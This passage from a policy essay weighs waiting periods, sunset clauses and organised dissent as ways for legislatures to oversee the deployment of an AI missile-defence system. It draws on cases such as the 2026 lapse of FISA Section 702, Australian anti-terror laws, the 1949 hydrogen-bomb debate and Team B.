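A state might also wait a year and then adopt a system that leaves its officers no time to think. In another policy brief from the project that Erskine led at the Australian National University from 2022 to 2025, Neil Renic of the University of Copenhagen argues that governments should keep some "slack" in decisions to go to war. He compares a decision process without slack to the supply chains that broke down during the COVID-19 pandemic because companies had kept no spare parts and allowed no time for delays. Such a process may work well in expected situations but fail in new ones, when people most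 need time to improvise.

Renic suggests using virtual reality to find out how fast is too fast. The missile-defence ministry could give officers the same simulated attack with ten seconds, thirty seconds or two minutes to respond, and record at which time limit they stopped questioning the AI system's advice. It could run the test during the waiting period and use the results to set a minimum time for human approval. Renic has not measured the effect himself, so the extra time might make no difference.

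Waiting can also make officials more confident without making them better informed. Erskine warns that AI systems can give "unwarranted certainty" to judgments about whether a war is permissible. In *Computer says, “war”* (2026), she and Steven Miller add that people already tend to accept what a computer tells them, and will defer even more if they think it reasons as they do. If the ministry spent six months running simulations on the same model of enemy behaviour, it might get a thousand reassuring results that all depended on one mistaken assumption.

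AI could help leaders make better use of the waiting period too. Nicholas Wheeler and Marcus Holmes, who also took part in the project, think it might help leaders in a nuclear crisis notice that an adversary is acting out of fear. They base this on theory and on thought experiments about past crises such as the Cuban Missile Crisis. A system that offered several explanations of an adversary's behaviour would be more useful for this than one that gave a single probability of attack.

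### A waiting period for the missile crews

Parliament could require the missile-defence ministry to wait nine months, including a winter. The clock would start when the ministry handed over the system's test records and a complete plan for replacing the crews. During the wait, the ministry would have to keep training crews at the usual rate, but it could let the system recommend targets.

By the end of the seventh month, reviewers would have to publish the error rates of the crews and the system in the same simulated attacks, some with civil aircraft nearby. They would also report how much time officers needed to catch the system's mistakes. The minister would then have two months to answer in writing. The minister needs a separate deadline because officials can take as long to respond to advice as their advisers took to write it, as happened during the gain-of-function pause.

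If intelligence officers expected an attack next week, parliament could vote by a five-sixths majority to let the system fire without human approval for a limited time. But it would have no reason to let the ministry disband the crews early, because that would not help stop the attack. The waiver could therefore cover only the authority to fire.

If the reviewers missed their deadline, parliament could give them one extension of three months. After that, they would have to publish whatever they had, and parliament would have to vote. The crews would stay until parliament approved the change, but the reviewers could no longer block the plan by leaving their report unfinished.

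## Do powers with an expiry date get reconsidered?

A law with a sunset clause expires unless its supporters find the votes to renew it, whereas a permanent law stays in force until someone finds the votes to repeal it. In the United States, either step normally needs the approval of the House, the Senate and the president, so any one of them can keep a permanent law in force or let an expiring one lapse. Advocates of sunset clauses hope that people who must ask for a power again will first have to show how they have used it.

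In a September 1789 letter to James Madison, Thomas Jefferson argued that every constitution and law should expire, because no generation had the right to bind the next. He calculated from French mortality tables that half of the adults alive at any moment would be dead in 18 years and 8 months, and rounded this up to a limit of 19 years. He thought the power to repeal laws was not enough, because factions and private interests could keep a bad law in force after most people had turned against it. Madison replied that a government might lapse by accident, and that each renewal would set off a violent struggle between supporters of the old laws and those who wanted new ones. The record of the past 25 years gives some support to both men.

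### How a power can expire

The simplest sunset clause sets a date on which a power expires unless the legislature passes a new law to keep it. Sixteen sections of the USA PATRIOT Act, which Congress passed six weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001, were due to expire this way at the end of 2005. Other clauses let a legislature renew a power without a new law. Canada's Anti-Terrorism Act of 2001, for example, allowed both houses of parliament to extend certain powers by resolution.

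In Britain, a minister usually renews a power by laying an order before parliament. *Sunset Clauses and Post-Legislative Scrutiny* (Molloy, Mousmouti and De Vrieze, 2022), a report for the Westminster Foundation for Democracy, describes two procedures for this. Under the affirmative procedure, both houses have to approve the order. Under the negative procedure, the order becomes law unless one of them objects, so a temporary power can continue through parliament's inaction, and the burden of acting is back on its opponents.

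A legislature can also require an independent review before it votes. Australia has done this for some of its intelligence powers.

Countries can use an expiry date to make themselves negotiate a replacement. In 1964 a group of countries set up Intelsat, an international satellite communications organisation, under interim agreements. Comsat, an American company, managed the satellites and began with 61% of the votes. The founders aimed to have permanent agreements in force by 1970, when they would know more about how the system worked and who used it. The talks overran by three years, but service continued because the interim agreements stayed in force until the permanent ones replaced them in February 1973. The United States could have kept its majority by stalling, but it accepted a limit of 40% on any member's votes, and Comsat later gave up its role as manager.

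A calendar date may come too late if AI speeds up technological progress. At ten times the usual pace, Jefferson's 19 years of change would happen in less than two. MacAskill has suggested that a rule could instead expire after a set amount of computation. Suppose a permission ends once the world's AI chips have performed ten times last year's computation. It would last ten years if annual computation stayed flat, about two and a half years if computation doubled annually, and one year if it grew tenfold.

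Like a limit on training, this measure would depend on knowing where the chips are and would not account for better algorithms. Drafters could reduce both problems by ending the permission at a set date or a computation limit, whichever comes first.

### The record of anti-terrorism laws

Most of the evidence on sunset clauses comes from anti-terrorism laws in Australia, Britain, Canada and the United States, which the legal scholar Andrew Lynch compared in 2012. Governments often passed these laws in a hurry and offered an expiry date to win over doubters. An international study by John Finn, cited by Molloy and colleagues, found that expiry has been extremely rare.

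In March 2006 Congress made 14 of the 16 expiring Patriot Act sections permanent. It gave new expiry dates to the other two, which covered orders for business records and wiretaps that follow a suspect from phone to phone. It then kept renewing both, along with a 2004 power to monitor foreign suspects who had no known link to a terrorist group. Emily Berman, whom Molloy and colleagues quote, examined the debates and found that Congress mostly relied on incomplete and sometimes misleading information, partly because it had not asked for better.

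In 2013, Edward Snowden revealed that the National Security Agency had used the business-records section to collect the phone records of millions of Americans. When the powers came up for renewal again in 2015, Congress let them lapse briefly and restored them only in a law that also ended the bulk collection. The deadline forced a vote, but the leak had supplied information that the earlier reviews lacked. In March 2020 all three powers expired after the House and Senate failed to agree on a bill that President Trump would sign. Agencies could still use them in investigations that had already begun.

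British renewals attracted little attention from members of parliament. Molloy and colleagues give several examples:

- When the House of Lords debated whether to renew the power to detain foreign terrorism suspects without trial in 2003, four members spoke, one of whom was the minister proposing the renewal.
- In 2006, 13 members of the House of Commons attended the first debate on renewing control orders, which restricted suspects' movements and contacts.
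- A Commons committee spent 32 minutes on whether to keep a later version of these powers for another five years.
- The first six-monthly debate on the Coronavirus Act 2020 lasted about an hour and a half. Parliament had passed the original act in about four days.

Britain's equality regulator complained that the government's two-monthly reports on the Coronavirus Act contained little information about how officials had used their powers or who had been affected. Members of Parliament who wanted to examine the act more closely would have had little evidence to work with.

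Australia's reviewers did gather evidence, but parliament ignored most of it. In 2003 it allowed ASIO, the domestic intelligence agency, to compel people to answer questions and to hold them for up to seven days. The opposition agreed because the powers would end after three years. *The Dangers of Sunsets in National Security* (Blackbourn and McGarrity, 2016) describes how parliament then renewed the powers for ten years, though a parliamentary committee had recommended five. In 2012 the official reviewer, Bret Walker, found no real or hypothetical case in which ASIO would need the detention power, which it had never used. Parliament extended the powers again in 2014, before the next review was due, and ordered two more reviews.

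Walker had also made nine recommendations about the questioning power, six of which would have limited it. By 2016 parliament had adopted three, only one of which was a limit. Blackbourn and McGarrity suspect that the overlapping reviews let politicians choose whichever conclusions they liked. Parliament repealed the detention power in 2020, so the reviewers may eventually have had some effect, but a power that was supposed to last three years had lasted 17. Even this much scrutiny was unusual. McGarrity, Gulati and Williams (2013), in *Sunset Clauses in Australian Anti-Terror Laws*, found only two federal anti-terrorism laws with a sunset clause.

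In February 2007 Canada's House of Commons voted 159 to 124 against extending preventive arrest and compulsory questioning in terrorism cases, and both powers expired. The governing party had no majority, which may explain much of the difference from Britain and Australia, where a government that controls the lower house can usually win a renewal vote however weak its evidence is. But Canada's parliament brought the powers back in 2013.

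Counting how many laws expire is not a fair test of sunset clauses, though, because a good law should pass its review. Finn argues that a sunset clause works if it makes legislators seek information and deliberate, even if they then renew the law. A 32-minute debate fails this test too, whatever the merits of the law.

Sunset clauses may work better for routine rules than for controversial powers. Since 2003 Australia has made most regulations expire after ten years unless the government remakes or exempts them, and an official review found the system effective overall. But in the United States, a 1990 survey found that 12 states had stopped their regular sunset reviews of government agencies because of the cost, lobbying by interested groups and how few agencies closed.

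### The lapse of Section 702

In June 2026 the US Congress let Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act expire. Passed in 2008, it allowed intelligence agencies to collect the emails, calls and messages of foreigners abroad from American companies without a separate court order for each target. The government says more than 60% of the president's daily intelligence briefing relies on this material, according to Michigan Public's *A key U.S. spy tool has lapsed* (2026). Agencies also collect messages that Americans exchange with the targets, and the FBI can search for these without a warrant.

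Earlier deadlines had produced some changes. When Congress renewed Section 702 in 2024, it wrote into law the FBI's internal rules for approving searches. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) reports FBI figures showing that searches for Americans' data fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 5,518 in 2024, then rose to 7,413 in 2025. The FBI had begun tightening its procedures before the 2024 law, so the deadline can account for only part of the drop. The deadline also gave critics a regular chance to ask for these numbers.

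That renewal lasted two years. In April 2026 Congress extended the power by ten days, and on 29 April the House passed a three-year renewal by 235 votes to 191. ABC News (2026) reported that the bill increased penalties for abuse and made the FBI justify searches in writing. It did not require a warrant. *Congress fisa section 702 45 day extension* (techyes, 2026) reports that a Republican had also attached a ban on digital currency issued by the Federal Reserve. The Senate did not pass the bill, and both chambers agreed to a second short extension, which ended on 12 June.

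Senator Ron Wyden, a longstanding critic of the programme, allowed this extension in return for a promise that the leaders of the Senate intelligence committee would ask the government to publish a secret 17 March court opinion on Section 702, as Nextgov's *House passes 45-day FISA extension after senators secure declassification deal* (2026) reports. They asked for it within 15 days. The government had still not published the court's order by early December.

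In early June negotiators seemed to be moving towards a three-year renewal of Section 702 with modest reforms. Trump then chose Bill Pulte, a housing regulator known for attacking the president's opponents, as acting director of national intelligence. Democrats who had supported Section 702 for years said they would not renew it while Pulte was the president's choice. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House intelligence committee, said that giving Pulte access to Americans' data would be like handing a machine gun to a five-year-old.

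On 5 June the Senate voted 47 to 52 against moving the extension forward. Seven Republicans opposed it, according to CBS News' *Senate fails to extend FISA surveillance program as deadline nears* (2026), and a key objection among them was the lack of a warrant requirement. Six days later the House rejected a short extension by 198 votes to 218, with seven Democrats for it and 19 Republicans against, according to Roll Call's *House vote puts surveillance authority on path to lapse* (2026). The extension would have had a majority if those 19 Republicans had supported it, so the row over Pulte does not fully explain the result, and the old dispute about warrants also mattered.

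EPIC's *FISA Section 702 almost certain to expire after House votes against extension* blames Republican leaders for refusing to allow votes on serious reforms. Senators from both parties had introduced bills that would have renewed the power with more protection for Americans. If EPIC is right, the sunset clause gave Congress a chance to reconsider the law, but the leaders who controlled the agenda blocked it.

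Hours after the House vote, Trump named the prosecutor Jay Clayton as his permanent choice for the post, which might have ended the dispute. But on 14 June he wrote that he would oppose any renewal without the SAVE America Act, a bill requiring voters to prove citizenship and show identification. Axios' *Trump ties FISA renewal to his stalled voting bill* (2026) describes that demand as unrelated to surveillance. Trump later withdrew Clayton's nomination and complained that the Senate was moving so fast that Pulte would be gone before Democrats voted on the surveillance law, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bill Pulte takes over as DNI with no FISA off-ramp in sight*.

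### What continued after the deadline

Surveillance continued after 12 June because a special court approves the programme for a year at a time, and it had done so in March. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains that existing orders, and the instructions to companies under them, remain valid until their own expiry dates, as does the companies' protection from lawsuits. The Brennan Center, which campaigns for a warrant requirement, calculates that collection can continue until March 2027, nine months after the sunset date.

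Himes warned before the lapse that no court had tested this arrangement. But in 2008, after an earlier law expired, the surveillance court considered similar wording and ruled that it could still make a company comply. A company that refuses risks a fine of $250,000 a day. Defense One (2026) noted at the time that it was less clear whether agencies could add new targets under the old approval.

Once the approval runs out, agencies will generally need a separate court order for each target, based on probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent. They had 349,823 targets in 2025, so they could hardly replace the whole programme this way. In June, two senior Republican senators asked the administration to prepare an executive order to fill the gap if necessary. If a president can recreate an expired power by executive order, a sunset clause gives the legislature less control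 over that power than it appears to.

The grace period made an accidental lapse much less dangerous, but it also removed most of the pressure to settle the argument. Glenn Gerstell, a former general counsel of the National Security Agency, thought it irresponsible to accept any risk that Congress could have avoided, though he did not consider the lapse a horrific risk.

After Democrats won both houses in the November elections, supporters of Section 702 tried to renew it before the new members took their seats in January. *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) reports that Senator Mike Rounds described a plan to attach the renewal to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. Himes argued for acting quickly because the next Congress would approve "a very different 702". Critics opposed acting quickly for the same reason. *Privacy Advocates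 to Congress* (Demand Progress, 2026) announced a letter from 27 organisations asking leaders to keep the renewal out of the defence bill.

Sledge (2026) reported in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* that Wyden was more hopeful about reform than ever before. In mid-November, negotiators had not settled whether the defence bill would include the renewal. If they chose a three-year renewal, as the House had in April, the incoming Congress could serve its whole two-year term without facing another deadline. It could still change the law, but reformers would again have to find the votes.

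Legislators withheld the Section 702 power because they distrusted Pulte, who would control it, and disliked its lack of safeguards. Both are reasonable grounds, but Congress did not calmly review the evidence and conclude that the power should end. The president then used the deadline to bargain for a voting law. A permanent power would have spared the agencies this dispute, but it would also have continued under Pulte without Congress having to approve it.

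### Expiry must come before the commitment

Expiry ends a permission but does not undo what people did under it. If a government publishes a model's weights under a one-year licence, people will still have their copies after the licence expires. A sunset clause can help only if it takes effect before the irreversible step, or if everything done under the permission remains reversible.

The missile-defence ministry could easily make a power permanent despite its sunset clause. Suppose parliament allows the AI system to fire without human approval for three years, and the ministry disbands its crews in the first year. When the permission expires, parliament must either renew it or leave the country undefended while new crews train. Members would almost certainly renew it, even if the system had performed badly.

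An expiry date could even make the ministry act sooner. A minister who expects to lose the renewal vote has a reason to disband the crews early, because members will find it harder to vote no once the crews have gone. Refusing renewal also becomes more expensive each year if a manufacturer has closed the production line for the old equipment.

People can also use temporary power to stay in power. MacAskill worries about leaders who use ten years of security to obtain another twenty. The same worry applies to sunset clauses, since the leader may control the institutions that vote on renewal. The German Enabling Act of March 1933, which let Hitler's government make laws without parliament, was due to expire in April 1937. By then the Nazis had banned every other party. A parliament of their own supporters renewed the act in 1937 and 1939, and Hitler extended it himself in 1943.

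A temporary permission for AI-run security forces should therefore exclude any task that could affect its renewal. The forces should have no role in guarding the legislature, policing elections or watching opposition politicians. The legislature would also need a way to enforce a refusal to renew the permission without relying on those forces. These limits would make a leader's first illegal step easier to see, though they would not stop a leader already willing to break the law.

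### Safeguards that expire

Sunset clauses favour caution when they apply to permissions but work against it when they apply to safeguards, because the protection ends if the legislature is deadlocked. In 1994 the US Congress banned the manufacture and sale of certain semi-automatic weapons for ten years. In March 2004 the Senate voted 52 to 47 to add an extension of the ban to a bill, but then rejected the bill. The ban expired that September, although President George W. Bush had said he would sign an extension.

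The lapse of Section 702 also removed a safeguard, the requirement that agencies get a court order before they target an American abroad. Congress had given the same expiry date to the entire part of the law that contained both provisions. Once existing orders expire, agencies can rely on an older executive order that lets the attorney general approve such surveillance without a court.

A bill reported in July 2026 would put a five-year limit on a rule about confirming targets. If legislators could not agree to renew the rule, it would end without anyone voting to end it. That might happen during a war, when legislators could be distracted and people would most need the rule.

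The case for letting some safeguards expire is that a rule written for today's AI may become useless or harmful, and armed forces may lose lives if they must follow an obsolete procedure. But legislators can force themselves to reconsider a safeguard without ending it automatically. They could require a published review and a vote every five years, and keep the rule in force until a majority votes to change it. Those who want to move faster would then have to win that vote, which seems fair when a mistake could be irreversible.

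Drafters also need to treat exceptions to a safeguard as permissions. Trump's June memorandum provides for one-year supplier waivers that can be renewed. A waiver from a safety rule on the same terms could become permanent through yearly renewals, much as emergency declarations often do.

### An expiry date for the missile-defence system

The two-period example can combine both problems, careless renewal and accidental expiry. Suppose the ministry lets the AI system fire for one period and keeps its crews ready to take over. If parliament always ends the permission for an unsound system and always renews it for a sound one, the arrangement is worth 10, against 4 for an irrevocable deployment. Now suppose parliament ends the permission for an unsound system only with probability *r*, and lets the permission for a sound system lapse with probability *a*, perhaps because of a quarrel over a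 voting bill. The arrangement is worth

4 + 6*r* − 8*a*.

If members renew everything after 32 minutes, *r* is close to zero and the sunset clause adds almost nothing. If they have an even chance of stopping an unsound system, the clause is worth having as long as the chance of an accidental lapse is below 37.5%. These figures leave out the cost of keeping the crews and assume the crews can take over immediately.

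Parliament could raise *r* by requiring an independent report, three months before the vote, on the errors that the system and the crews made in the same exercises. The minister would have to answer each recommendation in writing, so that members could not quietly ignore the recommendations the way Australia's parliament did. If the ministry withheld the data, the permission would expire.

Parliament could lower *a* by voting on the permission in a bill that contained nothing else. A majority could abandon that rule when it wanted to bargain, but would have to do so openly. A short grace period might also help. The ministry would need it less than the American intelligence agencies did, because when the permission expired, the system would go back to recommending targets and the crews would decide whether to fire.

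The first permission might cover two of the ministry's ten batteries for 18 months. It would end sooner if the manufacturer replaced the model with one that had not passed the same tests. The crews from those two batteries would stay on the payroll and practise every month. At the end of each exercise, they would have to take control without warning, so reviewers could check whether the crews still knew how.

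Parliament would have to cover disbanding the crews in a separate law, because the expiry of a law could not bring them back. The duty to keep them trained would have a review date but no expiry date. If parliament were deadlocked on the day of the vote, the system would lose its authority to fire and the crews would keep their jobs.

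## Does organised dissent change decisions?

Parliament could require the missile-defence ministry to obtain an independent report before any vote on its plan. But the manufacturer might be the only one to brief the report's authors, and the minister might never read the report. Adversarial review addresses the first problem, but it addresses the second only if the rules also specify who receives the objections and what they must do about them.

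### Four forms of review

A devil's advocate is assigned to argue against a group's preferred plan, whatever they privately think. A red team acts as the enemy and tries to defeat a plan or break a system. A government can also give two teams the same evidence and compare their conclusions, or let an independent body block a proposal. The table shows typical arrangements, which drafters can change.

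| Form | Who appoints it | What it may see | To whom it reports | Must the decision-maker answer in writing? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Devil's advocate | The head of the group whose plan it attacks | What the group sees | The same person | Rarely |
| Red team | A commander, a minister or a separate testing office | The system itself, or only what an enemy could learn | Whoever ordered the test | Sometimes, if it finds serious faults |
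| Competing teams | An official senior to both | The same files | That official | Rarely, though someone has to choose between the conclusions |
| Independent body with a veto | Parliament or the head of government | Whatever the law lets it demand | Parliament, and often the public | Yes in effect, since the plan stops until the body is satisfied |

A devil's advocate usually depends on the group's leader for their next job. A red team can show that a missile-defence system mistakes airliners for missiles, but it hasn't been asked whether the country should disband its human crews. Only a body with a veto can stop a plan by itself, so it also has the most power to obstruct. Some governments combine these forms. The Pentagon has required senior officials to review autonomous weapons, though in 2025 it cut back the office that oversees weapons testing.

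### Assigned and sincere dissent in experiments

In 1986 Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan asked groups of MBA students to analyse a business case using one of three methods. In devil's advocacy, half of the group wrote a recommendation and the other half attacked it until the group had a version everyone could accept. In dialectical inquiry, the other half also wrote a rival plan based on opposite assumptions. The remaining groups discussed the case until they reached a consensus.

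Both methods of organised argument led to better recommendations and assumptions than consensus, and dialectical inquiry produced the best assumptions. But members of the consensus groups were happier with their group, accepted its decision more readily and were keener to work together again. These differences may matter to a minister who has to run a department with the same people for years.

In *The utilization of individual capabilities in group approaches to strategic decision‐making*, Schweiger and Sandberg (1989) found that groups that argued did significantly better than their average member had done alone, while consensus groups did not.

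In a 1990 meta-analysis, Schwenk found that people who heard a devil's advocate made better judgements than people who did not, according to De Dreu and Weingart (2003). Valacich and Schwenk, in *Devil′s advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects*, add that devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry had both improved on unchallenged expert advice. Unchallenged advice is a low standard for comparison, because a government could also ask a second expert who disagrees.

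Experiments comparing devil's advocacy with dialectical inquiry give inconsistent results. In *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, Stone, Sivitanides and Magro gave 25 groups a complex planning task. This time devil's advocacy produced better assumptions, but those groups took longer to finish their plans. In *The Boundaries Extended* (1991), business students and experienced managers played a management game. Dialectical inquiry left their companies better placed for the long term than either alternative, and participants liked it more than consensus, the reverse of the 1986 result. Schweiger and Finger (1984) had already warned that the order in which people received the arguments might affect such results. Arguing seems to help, but a government can't tell from these experiments which method to write into law.

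The psychologist Charlan Nemeth studied whether it matters if a critic sincerely disagrees. Spirituality & Health's *How to make the best decisions* (2018) describes one of her experiments, in which participants decided how much compensation to award in a case. Each participant favoured a low sum and believed that others in the group did too. Another member then either agreed or argued for a high sum. Some participants thought this person sincerely disagreed, while others knew that the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate. The arguments were identical because the researchers had scripted them.

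People who heard the devil's advocate mostly thought of more reasons for their own first opinion. In a follow-up published in 2001, Nemeth and two colleagues counted and graded the solutions that groups proposed. In some groups, the others knew that the devil's advocate believed the assigned position. In others, they knew that the advocate rejected it, or did not know the advocate's opinion. Groups with a sincere dissenter did better than all three kinds of group with a devil's advocate.

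Nemeth said in Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil’s Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making* that "you can't argue with the person who's pretending". A sincere opponent may persuade you or be persuaded, but someone playing a part will keep playing it. She also said that a single challenger, even a mistaken one, makes it easier for others to speak up.

Sincere conflict has costs, however. De Dreu and Weingart's meta-analysis found that teams with more conflict about their tasks tended to perform worse, although they also cite an experiment in which teams made better decisions when their members had disagreed beforehand. Poor performance may itself cause conflict. Participants in these laboratory experiments also did not risk losing a promotion by objecting, as an officer in the missile-defence ministry would.

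### The advice against the hydrogen bomb

After the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, some American physicists and politicians wanted an all-out effort to build a hydrogen bomb, which they called the Super and expected to be up to 1,000 times as powerful. The Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency in charge of nuclear weapons, asked its General Advisory Committee whether to make that effort. The committee's members had no instructions to argue against it. A 1946 law had established the committee, and its chairman, Robert Oppenheimer, had directed the laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs.

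Eight of the nine members met on 29 and 30 October. They knew the secret designs and questioned senior diplomats, intelligence staff and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. In its report, the General Advisory Committee (1949) told the commission that no member would endorse a high-priority programme. Six members wrote that the country should never build the bomb, because it might become "a weapon of genocide". The other two, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, also condemned the bomb but wanted to invite other nations to join a pledge not to build it. They thought the United States could probably detect another country's test, and could retaliate with the atomic bombs it already had.

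The members put the chance of success within five years at better than even, rather than exaggerating the technical difficulties to help their case. As an alternative, they proposed making more nuclear material and developing atomic weapons for the battlefield. But they warned that scientists could find out whether a design worked only by building and exploding it. A delay would therefore have taught the government little about whether the bomb was possible, although it would have left time to negotiate.

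The commission itself split three to two against development. It attached the committee's report to its memorandum to President Truman, which is printed in the State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1949, National Security Affairs*. Commissioner Henry Smyth, a physicist, argued that a refusal would be "more easily reversed" than a decision to go ahead at full speed. The two commissioners in the minority wanted to approach the Soviet government secretly about arms control first and build the bomb if that failed.

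Truman referred the question to three people: Secretary of State Dean Acheson, Defense Secretary Louis Johnson and the commission's chairman, David Lilienthal, who opposed the bomb. Gordon Arneson, one of Acheson's advisers, told a Truman Library interviewer that Acheson had talked at length with Oppenheimer and two other opponents and "was not persuaded". Arneson also recalled that the four State Department officials involved did not need to convince each other because they all thought there was no choice. George Kennan, the department's leading opponent of the bomb, was not among them. Acheson had listened to the dissenters but then worked out his advice with people who already agreed with him.

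Truman complained that the military was rushing him, but according to History Today's *The Development of the Hydrogen Bomb*, he had little doubt about what he would decide. His final meeting with the three advisers, on 31 January 1950, lasted about seven minutes. He asked whether the Russians could build the bomb, and when the advisers said yes, he replied that the United States had no choice.

Truman ordered less than the all-out effort that day. His letter told the commission to find out whether the hydrogen bomb was technically feasible, according to the summary in NonPro Archive's *Page 4 from Truman. Papers of Harry S Truman* (2023). In the Truman Library's *Statement by the President on the Hydrogen Bomb* (1950), he promised to continue only until there was a satisfactory plan for international control of atomic energy. He set no date, and governments never agreed on such a plan.

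Truman also told the State and Defense Departments to re-examine the country's aims in peace and war. The paper that recommended this study, quoted in the National Security Council's *NSC 68*, raised the question of whether even a feasibility programme would prejudge the more fundamental decisions. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2025), Truman ordered an all-out programme six weeks after his first directive, influenced by the discovery that the physicist Klaus Fuchs had spied for the Soviet Union. The study reached him in April, about a month too late to affect that order.

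Whether the committee was right is still debatable. The United States exploded a hydrogen bomb in November 1952, and the Soviet Union tested a comparable design three years later. In *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb*, Herbert York, a physicist who had directed an American weapons laboratory, considered what would have happened if the United States had held back until August 1953, when the Soviet Union tested a smaller bomb that used some fusion. He estimated that an American crash programme started then would have succeeded between September 1955 and April 1956. In the worst case he found plausible, the two countries would have finished within months of each other, and the United States would still have had a large stock of atomic bombs, including a design with the explosive force of 500,000 tons of TNT. He thought it more likely that the Soviet Union, with no American explosion to learn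 from, would have needed until 1957 or 1958.

Restraint might also have left time for a treaty, though York put the chance of one at much less than even. He had reason to be cautious. Scientific American's *The Riddle of the Third Idea* describes how Soviet leaders took intelligence from Fuchs in 1948 as proof of an intensive American effort and strengthened their own. Andrei Sakharov, whom they recruited for it, later wrote that they would have seen American restraint as a trick or a weakness. This makes the committee's hope of setting an example look naive. It does much less to weaken York's argument that the United States could have waited safely, because his calculation already assumes the Soviet Union would have gone ahead.

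The committee changed some policies. According to York, the government went on to increase its production of nuclear material substantially, as the members had advised. But it built the Super despite the committee's objections, and later held them against its chairman, Oppenheimer. At a security hearing in 1954, a government lawyer made him account for the sentence "We believe a super bomb should never be produced", in an exchange printed in Time's *The Oppenheimer Case*. Oppenheimer lost his security clearance. Scientists who advised the government after that knew that they might later be questioned about their objections.

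### Team B

In the mid-1970s an advisory board of outsiders complained to the White House that American intelligence was underestimating the Soviet Union. In 1976 George H. W. Bush, then director of central intelligence, agreed to let teams of outside experts study the same secret files as the government's analysts. One team looked at the accuracy of Soviet missiles, a second at air defences and a third at what Soviet leaders wanted. "Team B" usually means the third team, led by the Harvard historian Richard Pipes.

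The organisers deliberately chose members who took a darker view of Soviet intentions than the CIA did. Their dissent was therefore sincere, as Nemeth would recommend, but it was all in the same direction. They made one useful criticism, that analysts counted weapons and assumed Soviet leaders thought about nuclear war the way Americans did. Some of their other reasoning was very poor. When they found no evidence that the Soviet Union had deployed a way of detecting submarines without sound, they suggested it might have deployed one unnoticed. They also expected it to build about 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, roughly twice as many as it did.

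The official estimate for 1976 was more pessimistic than earlier ones. Pipes gave his team much of the credit, but others thought the analysts had already been moving that way. Someone leaked the team's findings to the press around the end of the year, and several of its members campaigned publicly against arms control. President Carter still signed an arms treaty with the Soviet Union in 1979. The team had more influence after 1981, when President Reagan gave some of its members posts in his administration.

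The Senate's intelligence committee reviewed the exercise in 1978 and objected that Pipes's team represented only one segment of opinion. A fairer contest would have included a team that thought the CIA was too pessimistic. Such a team might have been right, because in 1983 the CIA concluded that Soviet spending on new weapons had hardly grown since 1976 and that its earlier figures had been too high.

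### Israel's devil's advocate unit

Egypt and Syria took Israel by surprise in October 1973. Israeli military intelligence had seen their armies gathering, but believed Egypt would not attack until it had the aircraft and missiles to strike deep inside Israel. After the war, the intelligence directorate set up a small department to argue against its own assessments. Israelis often call the department by an Aramaic phrase meaning roughly "the opposite is more likely".

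The department belongs to the directorate it criticises, but it is more independent than most devil's advocates. Its officers see the same intelligence as the analysts, choose their own subjects and write papers on threats that everyone else considers unlikely. They can send these papers to the head of military intelligence and to senior decision-makers without the analysts' approval, but the recipients do not have to reply.

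On 7 October 2023 Hamas fighters crossed from Gaza and killed about 1,200 people. Israeli intelligence had obtained a Hamas plan for such an attack more than a year earlier. The New York Times later reported that in July 2023 an analyst warned that a Hamas exercise closely matched the plan, and that a colonel replied that the scenario was imaginary. Israeli media have reported that in the weeks before the attack the devil's advocate department also questioned whether Hamas was still deterred.

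Little is public about what the department wrote or who read it. If the reports are right, its officers did their job and the army still failed to prepare. If not, they shared the mistaken belief they were meant to challenge. The analyst's warning is better documented. It complicates the lesson of Nemeth's experiments because she sincerely believed what she wrote, but the officer who judged her warning already held the belief she was challenging.

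A fair assessment of the department would need a list of all its warnings, including the false alarms, because the attack it failed to prevent is only one case. Officers who spend 50 years writing papers about unlikely dangers will sometimes be right by chance, and a general who acted on every paper would keep the army permanently mobilised.

### How much an objection tells a minister

The trouble with false alarms explains part of the weakness of assigned dissent. Suppose the ministry's reviewers object to 70% of unsound AI systems and to 10% of sound ones. Before the review, the ministry puts the chance that its system is unsound at 20%. If the reviewers object, the chance rises to

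0.2 × 0.7 / (0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.1) ≈ 64%.

A devil's advocate is assigned to object to every system, so a minister who puts the risk at 20% has no reason to change that estimate just because the advocate objects. She can learn only from the advocate's arguments, which she may not be able to judge. She would learn much more from an objection by an engineer who supported the last three systems.

Like a waiting period, a review is worth something only if the minister may act on the result. In the ministry's original figures, deploying the system without a review is worth 2 per period. If she always follows the reviewers, the ministry gets

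0.8 × 0.9 × 10 − 0.2 × 0.3 × 30 = 5.4.

If she follows an objection only with probability *h*, the result is 2 + 3.4*h*. A review whose delay reduces the result by 1 is then worthwhile only if she would follow at least about three objections in ten. But if the reviewers objected to everything and she always gave way, the ministry would get nothing, which is worse than having no reviewers.

Truman's *h* for the hydrogen bomb was probably close to zero by the time he met his advisers, since he asked them about only one fact, and they all agreed on it. Officials can make a review more useful by asking the minister, before it starts, what finding would change her mind. If she can't name one, parliament should know before it pays for the review.

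### Reviewers for the missile crews

A parliamentary committee, rather than the minister, could choose the reviewers of the missile-defence plan. To avoid Team B's bias, it could appoint some engineers who think the crews are obsolete and some who distrust the AI system. Both groups would get the same test records and direct access to the software. Before the tests began, each group would have to write down how many missiles and airliners it expected the system to hit, so that Parliament could later see whose predictions were better.

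A red team of former pilots and air-defence officers would design the simulated attacks, with decoys, jammed radar and airliners off their usual routes. The manufacturer would not see the scenarios beforehand. Because these tests could not show whether disbanding the crews was wise, the sceptical engineers would also write a rival plan, as in dialectical inquiry. They might propose that the system recommend targets in all ten batteries while half the crews stayed. A minister who thinks she must choose between full automation and nothing may find such a plan easier to accept than a bare refusal.

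The reviewers would have to report before the ministry set a date for disbanding the crews or signed contracts that depended on it. Parliament would receive their objections with the minister's written answers. Secret details could go to a committee with security clearance. A written answer can have as little substance as a 32-minute debate, but it would at least let members check later whether the minister had known about a fault.

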